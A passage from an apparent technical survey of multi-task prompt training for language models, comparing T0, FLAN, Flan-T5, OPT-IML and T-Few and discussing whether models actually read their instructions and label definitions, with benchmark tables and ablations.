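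The choice of datasets helped T0, though. Sanh and colleagues left out LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage and which GPT-3's developers had counted as sentence completion. T0 scored 18.7 per cent on the standard version, 27.8 with GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank prompt and 40.5 when it also used GPT-3's copy of the data. A GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5. The reasons for leaving it out are fair. LAMBADA requires a freely generated word instead of a choice among given answers, and GPT-3's developers estimated that the model had seen 57 per cent of the test examples in pretraining. But including LAMBADA would have made the count 9 of 12.

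T0 beat its base model on each of 14 further tasks from BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark of unusual problems. The gains were just as uneven, ranging from 0.5 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, to 37.5 points on a set about combining concepts.

### What more prompts and more datasets added

Sanh and colleagues retrained T0 with fewer prompts per dataset, keeping the 39 datasets and the number of training steps fixed. One version used every prompt that matched a dataset's original task, an average of 5.7 per dataset. The full T0 also used prompts that reversed the task, which raised the average to 8.03.

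| Prompts per dataset | Median accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets | Datasets with a higher median than in the row above | Datasets with a smaller spread than in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | – | – |
| 1 | 57.3 | 10 | no consistent change |
| 5.7 | 60.0 | 8 | 7 |
| 8.03 | 62.5 | 8 | 8 |

*The spread is the interquartile range of accuracy across prompts.*

A single prompt per dataset produced nearly three-quarters of the total gain. Further wordings helped much less, though they also made the scores less dependent on the wording of the test prompt. The T0 paper reports that the last addition of prompts improved the median on nine datasets, but its appendix figures show eight. About half of the average gain from that addition comes from CB, whose validation set has 56 examples, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore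 seems to come from training on many tasks in a readable form.

To test the effect of the number of training datasets, Sanh and colleagues trained two more models. T0+ added ten datasets that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation, for a total of 49, and T0++ added six more from the SuperGLUE benchmark, for a total of 55. Natural language inference, with five test datasets, was the only task still fully held out. They write that the median rose on all five between 39 and 49 datasets, but their appendix shows that it rose on two and fell on three, including from 81.23 to 64.98 on RTE and from 78.57 to 71.43 on CB.

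With 55 datasets, all five medians were higher than T0's, and RTE reached 84.84. One of the six added datasets was BoolQ, whose yes/no questions about a passage look a lot like entailment questions. BoolQ may explain the recovery, but no experiment added it alone. More datasets did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording. The spread across prompts narrowed on only one of the five datasets in the first step and two in the second.

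### HellaSwag: when the instruction gets in the way

HellaSwag gives the beginning of a description and four possible endings. The T0 prompts state the task, for instance by asking for an appropriate ending and listing four lettered options. With these prompts T0 scored 33.65 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The paper on FLAN, a similar model from the same months, had suggested that instructions are largely redundant when the task is already to finish a sentence. Sanh and colleagues therefore rescored HellaSwag without instructions, and accuracy rose to 57.93 per cent. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande (62.15 per cent, against 60.46 with them).

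Without the instruction, HellaSwag is plain text continuation, which is what pretraining teaches. T0 evidently had much of the knowledge it needed, but the instruction made that knowledge harder to use, which suggests that T0 did not fully understand the instruction. Removing the instruction might also make memorised passages easier to continue, but the 9 per cent of examples that turned up in the pretraining text are too few to account for a 24-point gain. The T0 paper gives no score for the base model without instructions, so the contribution of multi-task training to the 57.93 is unknown.

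### Does T0 read its instructions?

Sanh and colleagues stayed neutral on why prompts help, partly because of work by Albert Webson, one of their joint first authors. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, some of them deliberately misleading or irrelevant. They reasoned that a person who understood the instructions would do much worse with those templates.

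The first experiments fine-tuned models on 4 to 256 labelled examples. With 32 examples from RTE, the 3-billion-parameter T0 reached a median of 75.5 per cent with proper instructions and 76.0 per cent with an irrelevant sentence instead, such as a remark about zoning in American cities. The similar scores are only limited evidence that the model ignores its instructions, because 32 labelled examples can themselves show it what the task is.

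The zero-shot results are a better test because the prompt is then the only guide to the task. The results below are averages of the scores that Webson and Pavlick list for each prompt.

| What the prompt asks | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | T0++, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right question ("Does it follow that…?") | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| A related question ("Can that be paraphrased as…?") | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
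| An unrelated question ("Is this French?") | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Nothing relevant (a stray sentence) | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |

*Mean zero-shot accuracy on RTE in per cent, over ten prompts in the first row and five in each of the others.*

Sensitivity to the question's meaning increased with model size and with the number of training datasets. The smallest model scored almost the same with a wrong question as with the right one. The 11-billion-parameter model scored 14 points higher with the right question than with an unrelated one, and training on more datasets widened the gap to 19 points.

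T0++ still did not reliably do what the prompt asked. When asked whether the text was grammatical, it scored 77.6 per cent on RTE, about the same as with one of the proper instructions. Every RTE sentence is grammatical, so a model that obeyed the prompt would have answered "yes" throughout and scored 52.7 per cent. When asked the question about French, T0++ scored 48.4 per cent, close to the 47.3 per cent it would have scored by obeying and answering "no" throughout. That score could mean either that T0++ was answering the question or that it was confused, but its behaviour clearly varied from one misleading prompt to another.

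The answer words mattered more than the instructions. Webson and Pavlick paired their templates with "yes" and "no", with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", with arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog", and with "yes" and "no" reversed. For ALBERT, a 235-million-parameter model, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy with 32 examples by 22.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from an absurd question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a sensible one answered with "cat" or "dog", though people would find the second easier to learn.

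The irrelevant prompts did carry some information. They still put the hypothesis in quotation marks and ended with a question mark, which made them look like questions about whether the first passage supports the second. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation, the scores of ALBERT and the smaller T0 dropped substantially, while proper instructions worked equally well with or without it. So the models were using cues in the prompt, though not always the ones its author intended.

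Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied the effect of instructions during training. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on two versions of a large collection of tasks with written definitions. One version kept the full definitions, and the other kept only the possible answers, so that a paragraph about choosing the implausible part of a story became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Scores on new classification tasks were almost the same. When they repeated the test with the 3-billion-parameter T0, it scored 60.69 with the bare labels and 61.93 with the original prompts.

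Kung and Peng also measured how much of the gain came from learning the answer format. After training on one example per task, the share of valid answers rose from 27 to 97 per cent, and exact-match accuracy rose from 12.78 to 43 per cent, about the same as picking a valid label at random (42.6). This result depends on the scoring, because they required the model to generate the exact label. T0's main results come from rank classification, which chooses only among the valid labels, so even an untrained model answers in the right format. On Kung and Peng's classification tasks, T0 scored 34.03 per cent when it could write anything and 51.31 per cent when restricted to the valid labels.

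Their experiment has two limits. The 770-million-parameter model's prompts also included two solved examples, which could have made up for the missing definition. They repeated the test on the smallest T0, the one that barely reacted to the meaning of instructions in Webson and Pavlick's results. Larger models may get more from the wording.

Training without informative instructions may also work because the base model can already follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on answers without the instructions, and the models followed instructions afterwards. Models trained only on poetry wrote recipes on request. If pretraining supplies the link between an instruction and the right kind of answer, further training may only need to get the model to use it. Kung and Peng's result shows only that the training did not teach the skill,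 so it is compatible with a model that does read instructions.

### Do current models follow a definition?

People who use language models as classifiers often define each category in the prompt, as they would for a human annotator. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that accuracy fell significantly when the definitions were swapped or corrupted. This shows that definitions affect a model's answers, but not that the model follows them.

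Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated the effect of label definitions from that of label names by moving definitions between labels. For example, if "rally" and "march" swap definitions, a model that follows the definitions labels a report of a march "rally", while one that relies on the familiar meaning of the words labels it "march". On US protest reports, Mistral-7B kept the original label 55.8 per cent of the time and followed the new definition 10.8 per cent of the time. On party-platform sentences with 49 categories, the figures were 30.3 and 3.2 per cent.

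Fine-tuning on the dataset made this worse. Across two models and three datasets, agreement with the original labels rose by between 4.6 and 29.4 points, while adherence to the moved definitions increased reliably in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing the labels in the data, whether or not it uses the definitions to do so. Accuracy also improved, so a higher score doesn't show that a model follows its instructions more closely.

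Larger and newer models respond much more to the content of a definition. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, used Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 to label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, such as protest and terrorism. For a pair of definitions d and d′, they measured the share of the texts U whose label y changes:

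$$\delta(d,d') = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\left[y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}\right].$$

They then did the same for paraphrases that kept the rule and changed only the wording. For every concept and model, changing the definition altered 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels on average as paraphrasing it. For protest, changing the definition altered 40 to 47 per cent of the labels, while paraphrasing it altered 6 to 12 per cent. The label changes often made sense. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a school. All three models labelled it a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants, but rejected it under one that requires at least 50 and cited the minimum as the reason.

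The difference from Mistral-7B's behaviour probably comes partly from the models' size and age and partly from the labels. Mamaev and colleagues used INCLUDE, EXCLUDE and INDETERMINATE, which have no meaning that could compete with the definition, unlike "rally" and "march". This fits Webson and Pavlick's finding that answer words can outweigh the instruction. Mamaev and colleagues did not check the models' labels against human judgements, so their study shows that the definition matters but not how accurately the models apply it. They also picked many borderline protest and assassination texts, for which definitions are most likely to disagree.

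Wording still has an effect. Paraphrasing a definition of assassination changed 12 to 15 per cent of the labels. For Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrasing changed 12.1 per cent, but rerunning the same prompt changed 12.2 per cent in a small check, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be random variation between runs.

Giving a model a correct definition often fails to change a wrong answer. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful messages, each of which defined toxicity differently. Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8 per cent of the errors that models made when given just the task name, and high-confidence errors were especially persistent. Models also tended to do better when their own explanation of toxicity resembled the dataset's definition (a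 partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 model–dataset pairs, controlling for dataset).

Some of the remaining errors do not come from the model. According to *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a prediction can also differ from the reference label because the written definition omits the relevant distinction or because the label itself is doubtful. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models' answers shifted towards it, but their stated confidence did not fall. This result is more worrying for someone building a classifier, because confidence scores would not have revealed the mistake.

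## FLAN and its successors: how model size and number of tasks change the gain

At 11 billion parameters, T0 gained 19 points on average from multi-task training. A month earlier, in September 2021, a Google team had published FLAN, a similar experiment on another family of models. FLAN's largest models improved on held-out tasks, but those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse. Later experiments with up to thirty times as many tasks mostly found gains in small models too, so multi-task training may still help people who want a small classifier.

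### Holding out one cluster at a time

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment and inference, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of these templates reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. Their base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters, and they named the trained version FLAN.

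Sanh and colleagues trained a single model, whereas Wei and colleagues trained a separate one for each task cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of training. They also left out some closely related clusters, so the model they tested on natural language inference had never trained on paraphrase detection. Their classification prompts end with a list of the allowed answers, which shows the model what wording to use and should reduce the probability it assigns to synonyms.

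| Held-out cluster | Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| Inference | SNLI | 33.3 | 54.7 | 43.0 | 62.3 |
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 83.6 |
| Reading comprehension | OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
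| Coreference | Winogrande | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 72.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent, 137 billion parameters, 2021. The base model had up to 10 examples in its few-shot prompts and FLAN up to 16. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.*

On SST-2, FLAN's zero-shot gain over the base model is 42 points, but the base model gained nearly as much from five examples in its prompt. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, FLAN stayed 27 points ahead even when both models had examples. Part of that lead may come from how the tasks were clustered. Wei and colleagues put OpenBookQA under reading comprehension, while ARC, another set of science questions, was in a different cluster that stayed in training. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets, many of which are written as unfinished sentences.

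Wei and colleagues also trained versions of FLAN without instructions. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, a version trained with only the task and dataset name before each input scored 46.6, and one trained on bare inputs and outputs scored 37.3. Kung and Peng later found almost no such difference in a model with 770 million parameters, so model size or the kind of task may affect how much the wording contributes.

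### The size ablation

To measure the effect of size, Wei and colleagues held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, with no passage to read). They trained models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 datasets from the other task clusters. On the held-out tasks, the two largest models did substantially better than their base models, while the three smallest did worse. No model was between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the change from loss to gain could occur anywhere in that range.

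The FLAN paper's tentative explanation for the difference between small and large models is that learning some 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions. If so, adding more training tasks should make small models even worse at new ones.

T0 did not fit this pattern, since its 11-billion-parameter version improved while the FLAN model of similar size got worse. The 3-billion-parameter T0 also seems to have gained. It averaged 65.7 per cent on RTE with sensible prompts in Webson and Pavlick's tests, whereas the 11-billion-parameter base model had a median of 51.8.

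Sanh and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the base model or the prompts. LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model, so its representation of each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions and a decoder that writes the answer. LaMDA-PT was pretrained to predict the next token, while T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text. Sanh and colleagues also considered their prompts more varied in length and style than FLAN's.

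The explanation based on prompts has little support. Wei and colleagues trained with one, four or ten templates per dataset, and the number hardly mattered. With four datasets per cluster, it made no difference. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised held-out scores by almost 10 per cent. Sanh and colleagues' own prompt ablation had a similar result.

### Comparing architectures and objectives directly

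Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, tested the other two explanations by training six models from scratch. They pretrained each model on 168 billion tokens of the same web text, trained it further on T0's mixture of datasets, and evaluated it on T0's held-out tasks. Besides the two architectures above, they included a decoder that processes the prompt in both directions but generates output from left to right.

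| Architecture | Pretraining objective | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right decoder | Predict the next token | 4.8 billion | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Left-to-right decoder | Fill gaps | 4.8 billion | – | 50.3 |
| Decoder, prompt read both ways | Continue a given opening | 4.8 billion | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Decoder, prompt read both ways | Fill gaps | 4.8 billion | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continue a given opening | 11 billion | 41.7 | 45.8 |
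| Encoder-decoder | Fill gaps | 11 billion | – | 60.6 |

*Zero-shot accuracy in per cent on T0's eleven held-out datasets, before and after multi-task training, 2022. Guessing scores 41.7. Models pretrained only to fill gaps cannot usefully answer prompts before further training.*

T0's combination of an encoder-decoder and gap filling came out best by more than 5 points. But an encoder-decoder with the other objective came last, so the architecture alone doesn't explain T0's success. (The encoder-decoders have more than twice as many parameters because the comparison matches computing cost, not size.)

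The first row matters most for the dispute because it covers FLAN's combination, a left-to-right decoder trained to predict the next token, which gained 9 points at 4.8 billion parameters. Architecture and objective therefore change the size of the gain but, on this evidence, do not turn it into a loss.

One weakness is that the base model scored barely above guessing on this test, so training could hardly have made it worse. On another benchmark, which used GPT-3's carefully tuned prompts, the same base model scored 44.2, compared with about 33 for guessing, and rose to 50.4 after multi-task training. That benchmark is a less strict test of transfer because it includes three of T0's training datasets and a lot of question answering.

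The objective can also be changed late in pretraining. Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained the left-to-right decoder on gap filling for a further 51 billion tokens before the multi-task stage, letting it attend to the prompt in both directions. It scored 54.9, compared with 52.1 for a copy that continued next-token prediction for the same number of tokens.

### Super-NaturalInstructions: 757 training tasks

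Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors for *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Each task has a written definition, 57 words long on average, and a few solved examples. They kept 12 of the types for testing and dropped any training task that shared its source data with a test task. That left 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks in English.

The models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing from a list, and were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the output in the same order. Every model's prompt contained the task definition and two solved examples. Before training on the 757 tasks, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 30.2, only slightly better than copying the answer from one of the examples (28.5). After training, it scored 62.0. Fine-tuning T5 on 1,000 labelled examples of each test task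 gave 74.3.

Part of that 32-point gain must come from learning the answer format, since a base model that adds irrelevant text scores low on this metric. T0 scored only 32.3 on the same test. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that T0's short training prompts differed too much from theirs. If they are right, much of what T0 learned was specific to its own style of prompt.

The score rose steadily with the logarithm of both the number of tasks and the number of parameters. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks (48.4). Both scored well above the 11-billion-parameter model without this training, so the training almost certainly helped the 770-million-parameter model too. Using more than 64 examples per training task did not improve the score.

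Training on definitions and training on examples turned out to teach different things:

| 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

*ROUGE-L on the 119 held-out English tasks, 2022.*

A model trained only with examples performed poorly when it had to rely on a definition. Following instructions and learning from examples, two of the possible mechanisms of transfer, therefore seem to be largely separate skills, and a model learns the one it is trained on.

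### Flan-T5 and the Flan Collection: 1,836 tasks

Google then merged FLAN's datasets, T0's prompts, *Super-NaturalInstructions* and some reasoning and dialogue data into a pool of 1,836 tasks. The T5 models trained on this pool are called Flan-T5 and range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of architectures. They are usually tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, neither of which is in the pool. Iyer and colleagues list the 11-billion-parameter model at 54.9 per cent on MMLU with five examples, against 25.9 for T5 without this training. On BIG-Bench Hard with three examples, the scores are 45.3 and 29.5. Because the pool contains many other exam-style questions, MMLU is better described as a held-out dataset than as a held-out task.

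In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the tasks, from 8 up to the full pool, which tests the capacity explanation. Accuracy on MMLU kept rising as they added tasks for every model except the smallest, which has 80 million parameters and peaked early. Accuracy on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though it fell less in larger models. So training tasks do compete for capacity in a small model, but this mainly lowered accuracy on the training tasks, not on new ones.

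The same 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.4 per cent on zero-shot MMLU after training on FLAN's 2021 data, 46.1 per cent with an expanded version of T0's prompts, and 50.3 per cent with the full 2022 pool. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. FLAN's data can therefore help a small T5, just as T0's data helped a 4.8-billion-parameter decoder, so neither the data alone nor the decoder alone explains why the 8-billion-parameter FLAN got worse.

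Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in training improved few-shot accuracy more than any other design choice. Without the few-shot prompts, MMLU accuracy fell from 52.4 to 38.7 per cent with five examples, and even with none it fell from 50.3 to 47.3 per cent.

### OPT-IML: 1,545 training tasks and graded tests

Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections into a pool of 1,991 tasks and trained OPT, a family of decoder-only models, on 1,545 of them. With the 30-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024. Scores rose most on new kinds of task and on new datasets of a familiar kind, and stayed flat on tasks seen in training.

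The OPT-IML paper also reports results on FLAN's test datasets, so the two models can be compared. The averages below come from the published scores. OPT-IML's training included question-answering tasks but no inference or coreference tasks. FLAN held out only the cluster under test, so the version tested on BoolQ and OpenBookQA had trained on ARC, and the version tested on ARC had trained on BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

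| Model | Inference and coreference (11 datasets) | Question answering (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137 billion | 49.7 → 57.7 (+8) | 60.3 → 74.7 (+14) |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 38.0 → 57.9 (+20) | 42.4 → 68.9 (+27) |
| OPT-IML, 175 billion | 38.7 → 62.2 (+23) | 45.8 → 75.6 (+30) |

*Zero-shot accuracy in per cent, base model → after multi-task training.*

OPT-IML's gains look two to three times as large as FLAN's, mostly because the two papers prompted their base models differently. Wei and colleagues used the prompts that GPT-3's developers had tuned. Iyer and colleagues averaged their base model's scores over FLAN's instruction templates, which work badly for a model without instruction tuning. When Iyer and colleagues switched to the tuned prompts on 14 standard datasets, the zero-shot gain shrank to about 7 points at both 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. With 32 examples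 in the prompt, the gain was 3.9 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

On StoryCloze, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 80.3 before multi-task training and 80.1 after when given the tuned prompt. Averaged over T0's prompts, its score rose from 55.5 to 90.7. Much of the benefit of multi-task training is that users no longer have to find a good prompt. This may also bear on FLAN's size ablation. If the small base models there also had tuned prompts, their scores were already high, and a model that training had slightly damaged could easily score lower.

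Iyer and colleagues say that they saw no sign of FLAN's size threshold, since OPT gained more than 20 points at 30 billion parameters. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 30 billion falls in the gap that Wei and colleagues left untested. A better test is the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT that Iyer and colleagues trained on the whole pool:

| 1.3-billion-parameter OPT | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
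| MMLU, zero-shot | 23.5 | 34.9 |
| MMLU, five examples | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| RAFT (practical classification problems), five examples | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, three examples | 27.9 | 26.5 |

This decoder-only model has a sixth as many parameters as the FLAN model that got worse, but it improved on three of four tests. The gains are modest, and the training pool contains datasets of the same kinds as some RAFT problems.

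Longpre and colleagues found that including solved examples in training clearly helped. MetaICL, which trained a 770-million-parameter model entirely on prompts with solved examples, also reported gains. In Iyer and colleagues' trials, however, including them lowered the average score with five examples from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose. The trained models had come to depend on the marks that separated the examples, and changing those marks at test time recovered much of the loss. Iyer and colleagues left solved examples out of the training of their final models.

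### Small models in 2025 and 2026

The threshold FLAN found between 8 and 68 billion parameters has not held up as a general rule, because gains at much smaller sizes are now routine. Its cause is still unknown, since nobody seems to have rerun FLAN's ablation with a single factor changed.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which ranked 41 models on sorting customer messages by what the customer wants. Six base models could be compared fairly with their instruction-trained versions, and the instruction-trained version scored higher in every pair, by 0.012 to 0.095 on a combined score from 0 to 1. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.632, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 (0.600) and Mistral (0.565).

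These comparisons are less controlled than the experiments of 2021 and 2022. Developers now train on conversations and human preferences as well as labelled tasks, and they rarely publish a full list of their training data. Intent classification may well have been among the training tasks, in which case the scores do not measure transfer to an unseen task.

A small model can also gain from this training and still classify too poorly to be useful. In Aarab's comparison of zero-shot classifiers, instruction-trained Gemma 3 models reached an average F1 of only 0.28 at 270 million parameters and 0.36 at 1 billion, while Qwen3 reached 0.66 at 8 billion. The steepest rise came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. If there is a size threshold for classifying well today, it is at a few billion parameters, and it depends on the task. *Beyond Scale* (2025) found that small models detected signs of mental-health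 problems in text almost as well as large ones (an average F1 of 0.64 against 0.66), but both groups were much worse at grading severity.

For very small models, the gain may disappear. *CLASS-IT* (2025) gave instruction training to BabyLMs, tiny models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. After fine-tuning on standard classification tasks, at least one instruction-trained version always beat the plain model, but the differences were small and no version won consistently. Zero-shot accuracy hardly changed.

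## T-Few and RAFT: adapting a prompt-trained model with a few labelled examples

T0 was built to work from a prompt alone. Adding solved examples to the prompt made it worse, probably because its training prompts contained none, so someone who has labelled forty messages needs another way to use them. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) proposed T-Few, which keeps T0's weights fixed and trains about a million new parameters that rescale its internal activations.

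### Rescaling a frozen model

Ordinary fine-tuning would produce a full copy of T0's 11 billion weights for every new task. (IA)³, the method inside T-Few, instead multiplies some of the model's activations (the numbers that pass through its layers) by a trained vector. For example, the vector (1.5, 0, 1) changes the activations (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (3.0, 0, −1.0).

This happens at three points in each layer. In the attention step, the model compares a query for each token with a key for every token, and the match decides how much of each token's value to pass on. (IA)³ rescales the keys K and the values V. It also rescales the hidden activations of the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately:

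$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(l_{ff} \odot \gamma(W_1 x)\right)W_2.$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, γ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the three l's are the trained vectors. Every entry in these vectors starts at 1, so before they are trained, the (IA)³ model behaves exactly like T0.

In the 3-billion-parameter T0, keys and values are 2,048 numbers wide and hidden feed-forward activations are 5,120, so each encoder layer needs 2,048 + 2,048 + 5,120 = 9,216 new parameters. Each decoder layer needs 13,312 because it has two attention steps, one over the prompt and one over the answer so far. With 24 layers of each kind, the total is 540,672, or about one new parameter for every 5,000 existing ones. For the 11-billion-parameter T0, the vectors for one task take up 4.2 MB, and the vectors for 10,000 tasks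 would need about as much space as the model.

Liu and colleagues compared (IA)³ with nine other methods that train few parameters, using the 3-billion-parameter T0 model and T0's held-out datasets. (IA)³ averaged 64.6 per cent, against 63.3 for fine-tuning all the weights and 62.8 for LoRA, a popular method that trained 9.1 million parameters here. Prompt tuning, which Qin and colleagues had used in their meta-learning experiments, scored only about 48 per cent with 100 vectors. Its scores fluctuated widely during training, so the optimisation may have failed.

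### The loss terms and the fixed recipe

Ordinary training only raises the probability of the right answer, but rank classification also depends on the wrong ones. T-Few therefore adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{LM} + L_{UL} + L_{LN}.$$

The first is the usual loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the right answer. The unlikelihood loss, L_UL, is the average of −log(1 − p) over the tokens of the wrong answers, so it grows when the model finds a wrong answer probable. The length-normalised loss compares whole answers by their average log-probability per token, β:

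$$L_{LN} = -\log\frac{e^{\beta(\text{right answer})}}{\sum_{\text{all answers}} e^{\beta}}.$$

The earlier spam filter gave "spam" a probability of 0.20, "not" 0.20, and "spam" after "not" 0.90. If the message is spam, the usual loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. The unlikelihood loss is the average of −ln 0.80 and −ln 0.10, or 1.26, and is high mostly because the model gives "spam" after "not" such a high probability. The averaged scores are 0.20 for "spam" and 0.42 for "not spam", so the third loss is −ln(0.20 / 0.62), about 1.14. Adding the two extra losses to full fine-tuning of the 3-billion-parameter T0 raised its average from 60.7 to 63.3 per cent.

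The other settings are the same for every task. T-Few trains for 1,000 steps on eight examples at a time, with a randomly chosen prompt template at each step. With 41 labelled examples, the median in these experiments, the model trains on each one nearly 200 times. Before this few-shot training, T-Few trains the vectors for 100,000 steps on T0's mixture of datasets, which added another 1.2 points.

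Using a fixed recipe partly addresses Perez and colleagues' complaint that few-shot methods rely on large validation sets without saying so. However, Liu and colleagues chose the recipe's components by their scores on the same eleven held-out datasets that they later used for the main comparison, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Accuracy and cost

| Model | Use of the 20 to 70 labelled examples | Accuracy | Operations per classification |
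|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few, 11 billion | Fine-tuning | 72.4 | 1.1 trillion |
| T0, 11 billion | None | 62.5 | 1.1 trillion |
| T5+LM (T0's base model), 11 billion | In the prompt | 49.6 | 45 trillion |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | In the prompt | 60.3 | 100 trillion |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | In the prompt | 66.6 | 1,400 trillion |

*Mean accuracy in per cent on T0's eleven held-out datasets, 2022. The operations are estimates.*

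The T-Few paper's summary lists a score of 66.9 for T0, but the eleven T0 scores in its appendix average 62.5, the same average as in Sanh and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples therefore added about 10 points, not the 5.5 implied by the summary. Nearly a third of the gain comes from HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 33.7 to 67.1 per cent. T0 had already done much better on that dataset when the instructions were removed from the prompt, so the examples may have helped mainly by overriding instructions that lowered its accuracy.

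T-Few beat the largest GPT-3 on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on HellaSwag and Winogrande, where T0 had also fallen short.

GPT-3 needs more compute than T-Few because it is a larger model and has to reread the examples for every item it classifies. With 41 examples of 98 tokens each and a 103-token question, it processes 4,121 tokens per item, against 103 for T-Few. Caching the processed examples would cut GPT-3's compute about 41-fold, to roughly 30 times T-Few's. Training T-Few takes about as much compute as 20 GPT-3 classifications without caching. The training took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2 in 2022.

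### What the multi-task training contributed

The ablations don't show how much T-Few gains from T0's multi-task training, because every T-Few model starts from T0. Measuring that would require applying the same recipe to T5+LM. Liu and colleagues mention that T0 worked best in preliminary trials with several pretrained models, but give no figures. Their T5+LM score comes from a different method, which puts one example at a time in the prompt and averages the predictions. The 23-point gap between T5+LM and T-Few therefore combines the benefits of multi-task training and fine-tuning.

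The closest they came was to skip pretraining the vectors on T0's datasets, which lowered the 11-billion-parameter model's score from 72.4 to 70.8. But when they also removed the two extra loss terms, the version without pretraining did better, at 69.7 against 68.3. This small amount of additional multi-task training therefore helped only in combination with the extra losses, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the much larger amount T0 had already received.

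### RAFT: eleven real jobs

Standard research datasets may not resemble the work that people want classifiers to do. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collects eleven tasks that somebody had a practical reason to do, such as finding unfair clauses in terms of service or sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Each task comes with written instructions and 50 randomly chosen labelled examples in total, about as many as users of the classification tool Elicit had been willing to label. There is no validation set, and entrants submit predictions without seeing the test labels. They may train on other tasks, use the unlabelled test texts and search the web.

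The score is macro F1, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The human baseline uses the most common of five crowd workers' labels for each of 100 items per task. The workers had the same instructions and 50 examples.

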